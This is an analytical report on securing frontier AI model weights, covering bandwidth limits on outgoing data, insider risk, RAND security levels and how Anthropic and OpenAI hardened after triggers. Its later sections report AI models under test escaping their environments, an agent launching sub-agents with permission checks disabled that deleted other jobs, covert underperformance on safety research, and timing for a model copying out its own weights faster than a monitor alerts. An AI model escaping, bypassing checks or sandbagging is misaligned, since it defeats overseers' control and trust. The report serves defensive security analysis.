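A company without a shelter can still make its weights slow to steal. Because a leading model's weights fill terabytes, a thief who copies them over a network needs a fast connection or a lot of time. For a file of *S* bytes and a connection that carries *R* bits per second, the copying time in seconds is

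t = 8S / R,

since a byte has eight bits. The results for two sizes of model are:

| Limit on outgoing data | 10 terabytes | 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 10 gigabits per second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 22 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 9 days | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 93 days | 9 days |
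| 1 megabit per second | 2.5 years | 93 days |

These times assume that the thief uses the whole connection without a break. Anyone trying to hide among normal traffic would have to go slower.

Dean's forecast for *AI 2027* describes restricting high-bandwidth connections out of data centers as the main challenge in bringing weights up to SL3. He counts weights as secure if an attacker would probably fail to steal them within two months. A limit below about 15 megabits per second would prevent anyone from copying all of a 10-terabyte model over the network in that time. Slowing the transfer also gives defenders more time to detect the theft. In 2023, the State Department took a month to notice that someone was reading its email, and in a month a thief limited to 10 megabits per second could copy only a third of the model.

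This is one of the few strong measures that a company could start within days. Network engineers can unplug spare connections and set limits on equipment the company already owns. The limits would be weak at first, because an intruder who took over the equipment could remove them. The SL5 draft therefore calls for a hardware limit, which would hold even if nobody had detected the attack.

How much a bandwidth limit disrupts normal work depends on what the model is for. A limit of 1 megabit per second allows about 40 pages of plain text per second, which is plenty for a small research team. But a public chatbot sending 250 bytes of text per second to each of a million people would need 2 gigabits per second, enough to carry away 10 terabytes in 11 hours. Thiergart and colleagues designed their enclaves for internal use and suggest ways to save bandwidth, such as removing a model's intermediate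 reasoning before its answers leave. They have not yet set a figure for the limit.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some thought it extremely useful and nearly painless, while others thought it ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. Both groups could be right about different companies, since a limit that suits an internal research model would severely disrupt a popular public service.

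### Ways around the limit

A smaller model file takes less time to steal under a limit on outgoing data. Dean expects leading models to grow until early 2027 and then shrink as AI research makes them more efficient. A thief can also shrink the file by storing each number less precisely. Rounding from 16 bits to 4 cuts the file to a quarter of its size, usually with some loss of quality, and would shorten a 93-day theft to 23 days. The company would have to lower its limit as models got smaller, and at some point the limit would start to block useful work.

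The limit also has to cover every route by which weights could leave. IAPS points out that data centers have separate networks for managing their equipment, which could carry weights out. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker said that companies sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. A narrow connection at the data center doesn't protect those copies, so the first job is to find and delete them, which a company can do at any time.

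An insider may not need the network at all, since a single hard drive can hold 10 terabytes. Dean assumed that about 0.5% of staff at the leading US company were passing secrets to a foreign state, a rate he based loosely on the Manhattan Project. If each person's chance is independent, the probability of at least one spy among *n* people is

P = 1 − 0.995ⁿ.

That gives 99% for 1,000 people, 63% for 200, 39% for 100 and 10% for 20. The rate is little more than a guess, but the calculation shows why some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to weights to "the low tens". Others thought such a cut was unnecessary or impractical. RAND suggested narrow software interfaces as a compromise.

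A state that couldn't steal a model might try to corrupt it instead. A limit on outgoing data doesn't stop this sabotage either, because the harmful data is incoming. A company can't restrict incoming data as tightly, since training needs enormous amounts of material from outside.

### Ideas fit through any connection

The biggest gap is research know-how. Dean measured its theft in kilobytes, and a kilobyte takes eight thousandths of a second to send over a 1-megabit connection. He wrote that stealing secrets takes about a million times less bandwidth than stealing weights, but his figures of 1 kilobyte and 2 terabytes per month differ by a factor of two billion. At either ratio, slowing the connection would not protect secrets. IAPS notes that a researcher can also memorize an idea, which is impossible with terabytes of weights.

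Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found 44 ways to steal AI research ideas. Experts at their 2025 workshop worried most about leaks through people. They judged that even amateur attackers could use some methods, such as exploiting exposed passwords or former employees. The simpler remedies for these methods are quick, and many are already standard practice.

Protecting research secrets against a top state would be far more intrusive. The measures include a ban on remote work, travel restrictions and possibly living quarters on site. No one could belong to more than one of the most sensitive research groups, although AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from several areas. A company could announce these rules in a day, but researchers might leave because of them. In Dean's scenario, weights are protected from top states by the end of 2027, but research secrets are protected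 only in 2028, with the help of superhuman AI surveillance.

### Where the experts disagree

RAND's experts disagree about the top security levels, and which side is right matters a lot to a company with a deadline. If the SL3 measures are enough against anyone, the company can skip the special chips and shielded buildings, and so avoid most of the slowest work. If no system can seriously hinder a top state, even a finished SL5 upgrade would add little safety. In that case, the company would do better to avoid creating a model whose theft would be unacceptable, or to plan for what happens after a theft.

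Experts disagree partly because their professional backgrounds differ. In the study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, some experts from ordinary cybersecurity questioned whether soundproofing and protection against stray signals were worth the cost, while most of those from intelligence considered them essential. Intelligence officers' views deserve to be taken seriously because they know of attacks that the public doesn't. But they have also spent their careers in places where such precautions are routine, and may underestimate how much a company would lose by adopting them.

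RAND's experts agreed more on the basics. Many independently stressed the importance of modern, well-run security systems, without which the advanced measures don't work properly. They also agreed on the value of confidential computing, which protects data while it is being processed. RAND thought this was achievable soon but not ready for production in 2024. A company unsure which experts to believe could safely start with these two measures.

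None of the experts can point to a finished example. The two RAND studies covered which attacks would work and which measures would stop them, but gave no timetable. In Dean's anonymous polls at security workshops, respondents tended to think that SL5 would take more than six months even with top-priority government help. That estimate fits the Task Force's plan only if most of the work is already done.

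The main documents also have many contributors in common. Nevo worked on both RAND studies and the sprint proposal, and Asher Brass-Gershovich co-wrote the later RAND report and the IAPS report. Jason Clinton of Anthropic and Phil Venables, formerly of Google Cloud, contributed to RAND's first study and the SL5 draft. They are well qualified, but when their reports agree, it is partly because they have been talking to each other.

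The engineers' estimates are still useful, especially about what to do first. Chip designers know from experience that a new feature takes years, and builders know that shielding is easier to install before the walls are finished. Nobody has comparable experience of moving a leading AI company into isolation, so the six-month estimate deserves less trust than the advice to order the chips first.

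### The cost to research

Strict security slows research, and it may slow safety research the most. Much of that work consists of testing the newest models for bad behavior and trying out ways to control them, which requires broad access to the same systems the company wants to lock away. Under the SL5 draft, people who study a model's inner workings would have to do so inside an enclave, where they couldn't write and run code interactively because each new program would have to be tested and signed first. If approval took a day, even a ten-minute experiment would delay the work by a day, since researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next.

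Other drawbacks are harder to quantify. Researchers would have fewer colleagues to discuss ideas with and would be less able to use the latest models as assistants. Training across several sites might become impossible, because the draft forbids direct network connections between enclaves, and large amounts of data would have to be moved on encrypted drives. RAND found that the measures most harmful to productivity and company culture were also the most controversial.

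To limit the damage to research, Thiergart and colleagues would let experiments that don't need direct access to the weights run outside the enclaves, in confined environments with less human review. They expect AI models to write and run many of these experiments, so a company that has automated much of its research might lose less than one that depends on people. Safety work that requires looking inside the model would benefit least.

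A two-stage plan postpones most of these drawbacks. Nevo argues that developing the tools for SL5 does not in itself slow AI progress, which should make the preparation easier for companies to accept. But the slowdown begins on the day of the trigger, when the company has just built its most valuable model and its rivals may be close behind. Even if the company could be ready to switch on SL5 within six months, its leaders could spend several more months deciding whether to do it.

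## How AI companies have responded when their own triggers were reached

Some AI companies have had to decide whether a worrying test result or incident called for stronger security. Anthropic raised its protections in May 2025 for a model that might have crossed one of its thresholds, and in spring 2026 it moved engineers from across the company into security work. In August 2026, OpenAI paused work on a new model until it could tighten its controls. These are the closest real cases to a "harden on trigger" plan, though nearly all the dates come from the companies themselves.

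### Twenty months from policy to protection

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. The policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own protections. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the next level's protections in place before a model reached that level. Security at ASL-2, which covered Anthropic's models at the time, was meant to stop opportunistic thieves. By October 2024, the main trigger for ASL-3 was a model that could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

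Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic released on 24 February 2025, stayed below that threshold but did better than earlier models on some tests related to biological weapons. Anthropic then decided to give its next top model ASL-3 protections even if it had not yet shown that the model needed them, as it explained in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). It switched them on with the launch of Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. The length of the upgrade depends on where one starts counting:

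| Starting point | Time to activation |
|---|---|
| First policy, September 2023 | 20 months |
| List of planned ASL-3 controls, October 2024 | 7 months |
| Decision to protect the next model, after 24 February 2025 | Under 3 months |

None of these periods shows exactly how long hardening took. Many of the controls on the October 2024 list were already in place when Anthropic published it, so even the seven months leave out some of the work. The trigger was also unclear. On the day of the launch, Anthropic still hadn't determined whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3, but it couldn't rule this out. Its policy treated failing to show that a model was safely below a threshold the same as crossing it.

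Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) also set out what the company would do if it reached a trigger before its security was ready. Anthropic would first look for a quick substitute, such as moving the weights to a single-purpose isolated network. If no substitute was good enough, it would delete the weights. Meanwhile, it would not train another model of equal or greater ability. Anthropic didn't have to do any of this for Opus 4 because it had started preparing early. The case is therefore good evidence that early preparation works, but it doesn't help much in estimating how fast a company could reach ASL-3 without it.

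### What Anthropic switched on

Anthropic said it had added more than 100 security controls. The most important one for preventing theft is probably two-party control. An employee who needs the model weights must log in with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission soon expires. A thief who takes over one employee's account can't get the weights with it alone.

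Anthropic also began to limit how much data could leave the systems that hold the weights. It called these limits "preliminary" and did not publish a figure. It expected to lower them over time until a thief would find it very hard to copy a model before someone noticed. To set the limits, staff first had to find out where data was leaving the company's systems, which was useful in itself. Anthropic considered the limits a step toward keeping its weights on networks with no outside connection, which it thought might eventually be necessary.

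Other measures were more ordinary, such as the planned limit on which programs staff computers could run. Engineers had to cryptographically sign changes to sensitive code, and some changes needed extra reviews. About 5.2% of employees worked in security or related jobs, just above the bottom of the 5–10% range that Anthropic had said ASL-3 would require.

Anthropic had not finished the upgrade. It listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps but didn't say how many exceptions there were. Google took years to deal with such exceptions when it moved to zero trust. Outside auditors had reviewed an early design of the ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements, but the chief executive and another Anthropic officer decided whether the company had met the standard.

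### A narrower promise about insiders

On 14 May 2025, eight days before activation, Anthropic changed which of its own employees the standard covered. Anthropic described this as a minor revision to a footnote. The two versions compare as follows:

| | Version 2.0, October 2024 | Version 2.2, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders the controls should stop | Most | "Basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process the weights |
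| Insiders out of scope | Highly sophisticated ones working for a state | All state-compromised insiders, and all "sophisticated" ones |
| Meaning of "sophisticated" | Undefined | Anyone with lasting access to those systems, or able to request temporary access |
| States that specifically target Anthropic | Out of scope | Out of scope |

The new definition classifies insiders by access rather than skill. Employees who are allowed to request access to the weights count as "sophisticated insiders", and other employees count as "basic" unless a state has recruited them. The revision therefore excluded the people who could most easily steal a model. Read literally, it might also exclude staff at the cloud companies that run Anthropic's models.

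Two-party control still makes theft harder for many of these people, so Anthropic was not ignoring them. It may have decided that no company could meet the October wording, which would be a fair reason to change it. But the change made the standard easier to meet, and it came just before Anthropic had to judge its own compliance. Nobody outside the company can tell whether Anthropic would have met the earlier version.

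In 2023, Anthropic wanted ASL-3 to make theft a significant expense even for a state. By October 2024, it had already put state operations aimed specifically at the company out of scope, along with about ten other groups with state-level resources. It still promised protection against states' broad, untargeted attacks.

Anthropic's ASL-3 differs from RAND's SL3, despite the matching numbers. RAND defined SL3 as protection against cybercrime syndicates and insiders. A company could meet the May 2025 version of ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3 because it lacked protection against employees who can access the model weights.

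### A gap that opened on the first day

The second half of ASL-3 deals with misuse and includes classifiers, separate AI models that monitor conversations and block help with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers did not run on the platforms where Anthropic's contractors chat with its models to give feedback. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access to these platforms and that outside vendors, rather than Anthropic, had vetted them.

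The setting that turned off Anthropic's classifiers also turned off the log of what they would have caught, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary by the security blog ai.rud.is of the document in which Anthropic disclosed the problem. Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

The missing classifiers didn't make the weights easier to steal, but they show that when Anthropic made its announcement in May 2025, it had installed the tools without yet covering all users. The company was unusually motivated and had prepared for months, but it still missed a large group of users for almost a year.

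### From requirement to recommendation

Anthropic's 2025 policy also had a trigger that required at least ASL-4 security, which would protect the weights from state attackers, if a model could dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic had not yet written the details.

Anthropic dropped this requirement in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for the whole industry once AI can automate research or help a well-funded team design new biological weapons. Anthropic says it can't commit to the recommendation alone. But if it had a clear lead in highly capable models, it says it would delay development until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the risk of catastrophe.

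The recommendation is much stricter on insiders than ASL-3. Under it, companies should prevent even an employee with the highest level of access, including the chief executive, from using the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's plan relies largely on monitoring. The company aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development and have AI models search them for suspicious behavior by people or other models. In a public list of safety goals, Anthropic (2026) set a target of 1 January 2027 for moving toward this.

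These goals are easier to check than a general promise because they have dates. But Anthropic calls them goals rather than hard commitments, and can revise them.

### The April 2026 push

The best evidence of how fast Anthropic can work under pressure comes from spring 2026. In early April, the company put strengthening its security ahead of other work, including research where necessary, because it had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defenses. Its Mythos models were capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and AI agents were doing so much work inside the company that its older access controls were no longer suitable.

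Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Some researchers also left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before it could return to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

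In two or three months, Anthropic reduced the number of people and automated accounts with permanent access to systems holding model weights or customer data. It blocked all outgoing traffic from its computing clusters unless someone had allowed it, and required internal services to verify each other's identity, as in a zero-trust design. It also retired old infrastructure and became better at detecting unexpected activity on its machines.

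This was quick for changes to systems in daily use, and the effort was small by the standards of a large technology company. If all 150 engineers worked on it full-time for two and a half months, they contributed

150 × 2.5 / 12 ≈ 31 person-years,

or about a thousandth of what Microsoft reported for the first phase of its security initiative. The figure leaves out Anthropic's security staff and the researchers. Even so, a young company with one especially valuable asset seems able to change its defenses with far fewer people than Microsoft needed.

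The upgrade continued after a team met its exit criteria. Anthropic's broader goal is to complete a "strong majority" of a long list of security improvements by 1 July 2027, almost 15 months after the push began. In October 2026, it added physical security to this goal because it was building more of its own data centers. The company hasn't published the list, the exit criteria or the share of its systems that the April changes cover.

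### What the push delayed

Anthropic moved some people to this work from its preparations for stronger security. On 5 May 2026, it postponed the deadline for the first phase of two long-range projects, one of them a trial of research under extreme security, from 15 May to 30 September. It thought immediate hardening would bring a larger safety benefit. That may well be true, but the SL5 draft recommends starting the slowest work first, and a company with limited staff can't always do both.

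In the same update, Anthropic said its early discussions had made it doubt that isolated networks could work within the one to two years in which powerful AI might arrive. This doubt matters because RAND's SL5 and the SL5 Task Force's design both rely on isolated networks, and because Anthropic knows its own work better than any outside engineer does.

By 19 October, Anthropic had built prototype environments and was running work in them to measure how much productivity it would lose. It had listed the controls it would need and started using some of them routinely. It planned to move some systems that run finished models into isolated environments "in the near future". It had put little effort into the matching physical protections, which include some of the slowest parts of an SL5 upgrade. Anthropic said it had broadly achieved the substance of the goal, but it did not say whether it still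 doubted that isolated networks were feasible.

### What the August 2026 risk report admits

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August 2026. According to ai.rud.is, sophisticated insiders and states using chains of previously unknown flaws remained outside the scope of Anthropic's protections for model weights. Anthropic wrote that no leading AI developer, itself included, could yet stop such attackers. Companies rarely gain by admitting this, so the statement is more believable than most self-reports.

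Anthropic listed ten main controls, such as limits on outgoing data, two-person approval and a fresh login every hour for powerful cloud accounts. It removed its caveats about six of the ten from the public version and didn't say which six. Hiding weaknesses from attackers is reasonable, but readers then can't judge how well the controls work.

The company expected its weights to become harder to protect. It was adding computing sites from providers with uneven security, and attackers with better AI could improve faster than its defenses. Closing other ways to misuse a model would also make stealing the weights more attractive. A company in this position has to keep improving its defenses to stay at the same security level, even after it finishes an upgrade.

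The risk report also describes what can happen when a control doesn't cover everyone. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended job on a cluster with very sensitive resources, and neither the employee's AI use nor the agents' work was automatically monitored. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. The company noticed because the jobs were gone. It has since added controls that would very likely have blocked this, but its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee and every use of sensitive clusters.

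Anthropic did not have to get an external review of the report. Its July policy requires one only when a report has major redactions and covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, could have requested an external review but had not, according to the blogger Zvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

### The incidents of summer 2026

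In 2026, models under test at several companies reached outside computer systems without permission. OpenAI's case, which affected the AI platform Hugging Face, became public in July and led to the following steps:

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts to review records of its own tests |
| 30 July | Anthropic reports three incidents |
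| 7 August | OpenAI pauses internal activities on its new model, Astra |
| 18 August | OpenAI describes its new controls; Astra work is still on hold |
| 31 August | Anthropic says it has resumed its tests and most of the training it had paused |
| 4 November | OpenAI publishes a study of Astra's work on research tasks |

OpenAI has come closer than any other company to following a "harden on trigger" plan. Its tests suggested that its Astra model might reach the "critical" level for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework, the frontier safety policy it first published in December 2023. OpenAI stopped work on the model until it could meet stricter security requirements (Maundrill, 2026, *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*). It also paused some other work with models that could run code or use the internet, slowed its testing, and put on hold its largest planned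 run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error.

In the 18 August update, OpenAI said it had started running such work in closed-off environments, isolating networks and testing its security continuously. A new monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behavior. That would be too late to stop a model from sending out its own weights over a fast connection, since 10 terabytes can be transferred in 13 minutes at 100 gigabits per second. Monitoring therefore works best together with limits on outgoing data.

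OpenAI kept Astra on hold while it moved the model's work to the new environment. The pause must have ended by 4 November, when OpenAI reported in "Covert underperformance on safety research tasks" how the model had behaved in work for its staff. The required upgrade therefore took at most 89 days from the pause, if the company kept to its own condition. That is fast for an upgrade that includes such a move, and it was possible partly because OpenAI stopped the work first, since engineers can move a system much more easily when nobody is using it.

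Anthropic also paused some work before making fixes. It stopped outside cyber tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and halted its riskier training environments for several weeks. Within about a month, it had built a classifier that alerts a human and blocks an attempted escape before the model can act. It moved its riskiest internal cyber tests to stronger isolation and gave outside testers a list of precautions. At the end of August, some training environments were still waiting for manual review or a better classifier.

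These measures overlap with protection against theft, but their purpose is to keep a model from getting out. Anthropic said the incidents it reported happened in another organization's test environment, so weaknesses in its own internal security had not contributed to them. Isolation and monitoring would also hinder theft, but they would do less to stop a trusted employee with permission to handle the weights.

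### Noticing took longer than fixing

Anthropic often reacted quickly once it knew about a problem, but took much longer to find out. In April 2026, contractors at data-labeling companies used a flaw to obtain a key to its models, including one it had not generally released. They had access for about two weeks, according to ai.rud.is. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of learning about the access. The contractors did not reach any model weights.

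The test incidents went unnoticed for longer. The earliest happened in April, and Anthropic missed it for about three months, according to a letter to the company from the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman. Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI's disclosure. Casar's office argues that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggests the company's own systems would have caught the incidents. Anthropic concedes that it generally reviewed only a sample of test records, after the fact.

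| Problem | Time before Anthropic stopped or noticed it |
|---|---|
| Contractors with a stolen key | About 2 weeks |
| First test incident | About 3 months |
| Missing classifiers on contractor platforms | About 11 months |

For these three problems, better detection would have saved far more time than faster engineering. A theft might take even longer to discover, because a thief tries to hide and copying a file leaves the original in place.

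### A delay for different safeguards

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company was holding back its latest model for six more weeks, until 11 January 2027. He said the delay could last longer if the company's safety and security progress wasn't good enough by then. He thought that without matching safeguards, the model was more likely to help criminals or take unauthorized actions such as hacking, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

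According to the two passages that Johnson quotes, Anthropic had paused general releases because the classifiers that block misuse were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. It had also limited its own staff's use of a model while it continued testing and improved its monitoring and controls. Neither passage mentions the theft of weights. Someone who steals a model can run it without Anthropic's classifiers or monitoring, so the six weeks are not an estimate of how long it takes to protect weights from theft.

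The delay makes it somewhat more believable that Anthropic will keep its promises about costly security, because it gave up six weeks of sales from a finished product with competitors close behind and no law requiring it to. But six weeks is short compared with the one or two years that a shielded building could take. Amodei also said he hoped to influence the rest of the industry, and suggested that Anthropic would not keep waiting while competitors overtook it.

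### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind and Meta have published similar policies, but much less is public about what they did afterwards. Google DeepMind recommends SL2 for a model that gives significant help with weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic responds to nearly the same trigger with ASL-3, which should stop organized criminals as well as opportunists. Two companies could therefore detect the same danger, follow their own policies fully, and end up with quite different protection.

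In August 2025, Google reported that its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model had reached an early warning level for such weapons. Google's corporate systems had presumably passed SL2 long before, given the company's security work since Operation Aurora, so the warning may not have required any new protection against theft. That would be a good result, but it wouldn't show how quickly Google can raise its security.

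In its February 2025 framework, Meta said it would stop developing a model with "critical" risks and let only a small number of experts use it. It would protect the model from theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practical, which leaves Meta to decide how much protection is enough. Meta has also released the weights of many of its models for anyone to download, and later security upgrades can't protect those. According to Johnson, Google and Meta were among the companies whose models got out of test environments in 2026.

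### What the ratings show

Two outside estimates use RAND's scale. In May 2025, Thiergart of the SL5 Task Force judged that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving on to SL3. On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. If both are right, these two companies took about 19 months to complete most of one level, even with the April push and the changes after July.

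That calculation is rough because Thiergart was describing a group of companies, while the newspaper's report covered two, and the judges may have drawn the line for SL3 in different places. The scale also has no agreed test for passing a level.

Anthropic objected that RAND's reviewers lacked access to its internal systems. This is a serious limitation, because outside reviewers can't see most of a company's controls and might rate it too low. But they also can't see gaps in those controls. For 11 months, anyone relying on Anthropic's public documents would have thought its classifiers were running for 50,000 people when they were not. The lack of access makes RAND's rating less certain, but it doesn't show that the rating should be higher.

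The ratings fit what Anthropic says about itself. It claims protection against criminal groups but not against insiders with access to the weights. RAND's SL3 requires protection against insiders, so a rating just below SL3 is about what one would expect. Neither Anthropic's account nor the newspaper's suggests that a leading company has reached SL4, the level that Anthropic and Google DeepMind recommend for AI that can automate AI research.

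Self-reports are most useful for dates, staffing and admitted failures. They are much weaker evidence that a control would stop an attack, since a company can honestly believe in a flawed control. An outside team with access could look for such flaws. Johnson reports that Anthropic has given METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture "employee-like access" to its models, but this access is for testing how the models behave. Testing protection against theft would require a team with permission to try to steal the weights, and Anthropic would have to publish whether the team succeeded.

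## Comparing hardening times with the pace of AI progress

No leading AI company is known to have reached SL4. How much that matters depends on how soon AI can automate AI research. Based on evidence from 2026, a company may get months rather than years of warning, though forecasters disagree widely.

### How fast the measures moved in 2026

Anthropic estimates that Claude led under 1% of the company's research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August, with people supervising the work. These figures, published in September, are based on ratings from Anthropic's own models, so the exact values may be off. But only very large errors in the ratings could explain the whole rise.

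Scores on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March, people could solve all of it and the best AI models scored under 1%. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on that setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. ARC-AGI-3 isn't a security test, but its history shows that a company can see models fail almost all of a test just eight months before one solves it completely.

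METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, based on estimates of how long each of METR's software tasks takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long a model can work alone. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a 16-hour result as the time Claude Mythos Preview could work, which is a common misreading of the measure.

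| Model | METR published the result | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | At least 16 hours |

Even people who study AI progress professionally expected it to be slower. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, she thought her forecast was much too low, partly because of the Opus 4.6 result, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

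By May, METR's tasks had become too easy for the best models, and METR warned that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, it published results from longer, more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, concluded that these abilities were also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, and gives the doubling time in METR's original plot as four months. Cotra put the average for 2019 to 2025 at about one doubling every seven months.

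### Turning a trend into a warning time

A company can use a doubling time to estimate how much warning a trigger would give. Suppose it sets the trigger at tasks of length L₁ and needs the higher protection once models can do tasks of length L₂. If task length doubles every *d* months, then

warning time = d × log₂(L₂ / L₁).

Suppose the trigger is set at 16-hour tasks and the danger point at tasks that take an expert a working month, or about 167 hours. The warning time is 14 months if task length doubles every four months, and 24 months if it doubles every seven. The danger point is arbitrary, since nobody knows which task length would make a model worth a major state operation.

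The formula can also be used to find the trigger that gives a required amount of warning. In the earlier example of a company that converts its own office for classified work, the room and network took at least 23 months. To get that much warning of month-long tasks at the faster doubling time, the company would have needed a trigger at tasks of about three hours. Between August and December 2025, the best models began to succeed about half the time at tasks that take an expert that long. A company worried about month-long tasks should therefore have started the conversion a year or more ago.

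Errors in measuring the horizon also affect the warning time. The pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but one plausible kind of systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a four-month doubling time, a shift of that size would change the warning time by almost five months. METR's range for Opus 4.6 was wider still, from 5.3 to 66 hours, equivalent to about 15 months of progress.

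Measuring AI progress by task length can also mislead. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Models therefore got from three minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A company that uses the trend to size its buffer should use the part above 30 minutes.

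### Signs that AI is speeding up its own development

If AI is now accelerating AI research, extrapolating from a past trend overestimates the time left to raise security. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026 to find out whether it was. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

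Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI and called that judgment very uncertain.

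If AI progress doubles in speed, a 12-month warning time at the old pace shrinks to six months. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times, which would leave about nine months or four. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check much of the evidence about the pace of AI progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because publishing it could help other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, and says the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

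Cotra took the finding further. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, pointed out that researchers control only part of what makes models better, since the rest comes from larger computers. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, better methods must arrive two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods also takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, then

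speed-up in finding methods = √(speed-up in research labor),

so labor must have become four to nine times as productive. Researchers also use up the easiest ideas sooner, which brings her guess to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

She thinks the acceleration could compound, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Each step in this argument depends on a rough assumption, and METR did not publish that forecast. But even a simple speedup is a problem for "harden on trigger" plans. If AI lets a researcher do ten months of work in one but doesn't speed up building inspections, a warning period measured in research progress gets shorter while the slowest part of the upgrade takes as long as before.

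*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), includes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's figures on Claude's share of the company's research. Todd expects Claude to be leading that research by mid-2027 and thinks near-full automation is plausible by the end of that year. Those dates are about seven and 13 months from December 2026, which is too soon to convert and accredit a building if work has not already begun.

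According to Mowshowitz, the speed-up that METR measured came several months earlier than the *AI 2027* scenario projected. The scenario's security forecast has been more accurate. In April 2025, Dean expected leading US companies to stay at SL2 until 2026 and then to have enough reason to reach SL3, which is about where they are. If both comparisons are right, AI research has moved faster than the scenario projected, while security has improved only about as fast as projected.

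### Reasons to expect slower progress

Real work may be much harder for AI than benchmarks suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI for their own work. At an 80% success rate, task lengths extrapolated from METR's measure were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If task lengths double every four months, those gaps equal 20 or 21 months of progress. The real delay could be longer, because Naam also found that OpenAI's internal figure grew far more slowly from June to October than forecast.

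METR's results give some support to this view. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training by trial and error works best when a computer can check the answer, as it can in mathematics and coding. Progress in deciding what to research next could therefore lag well behind progress in those fields.

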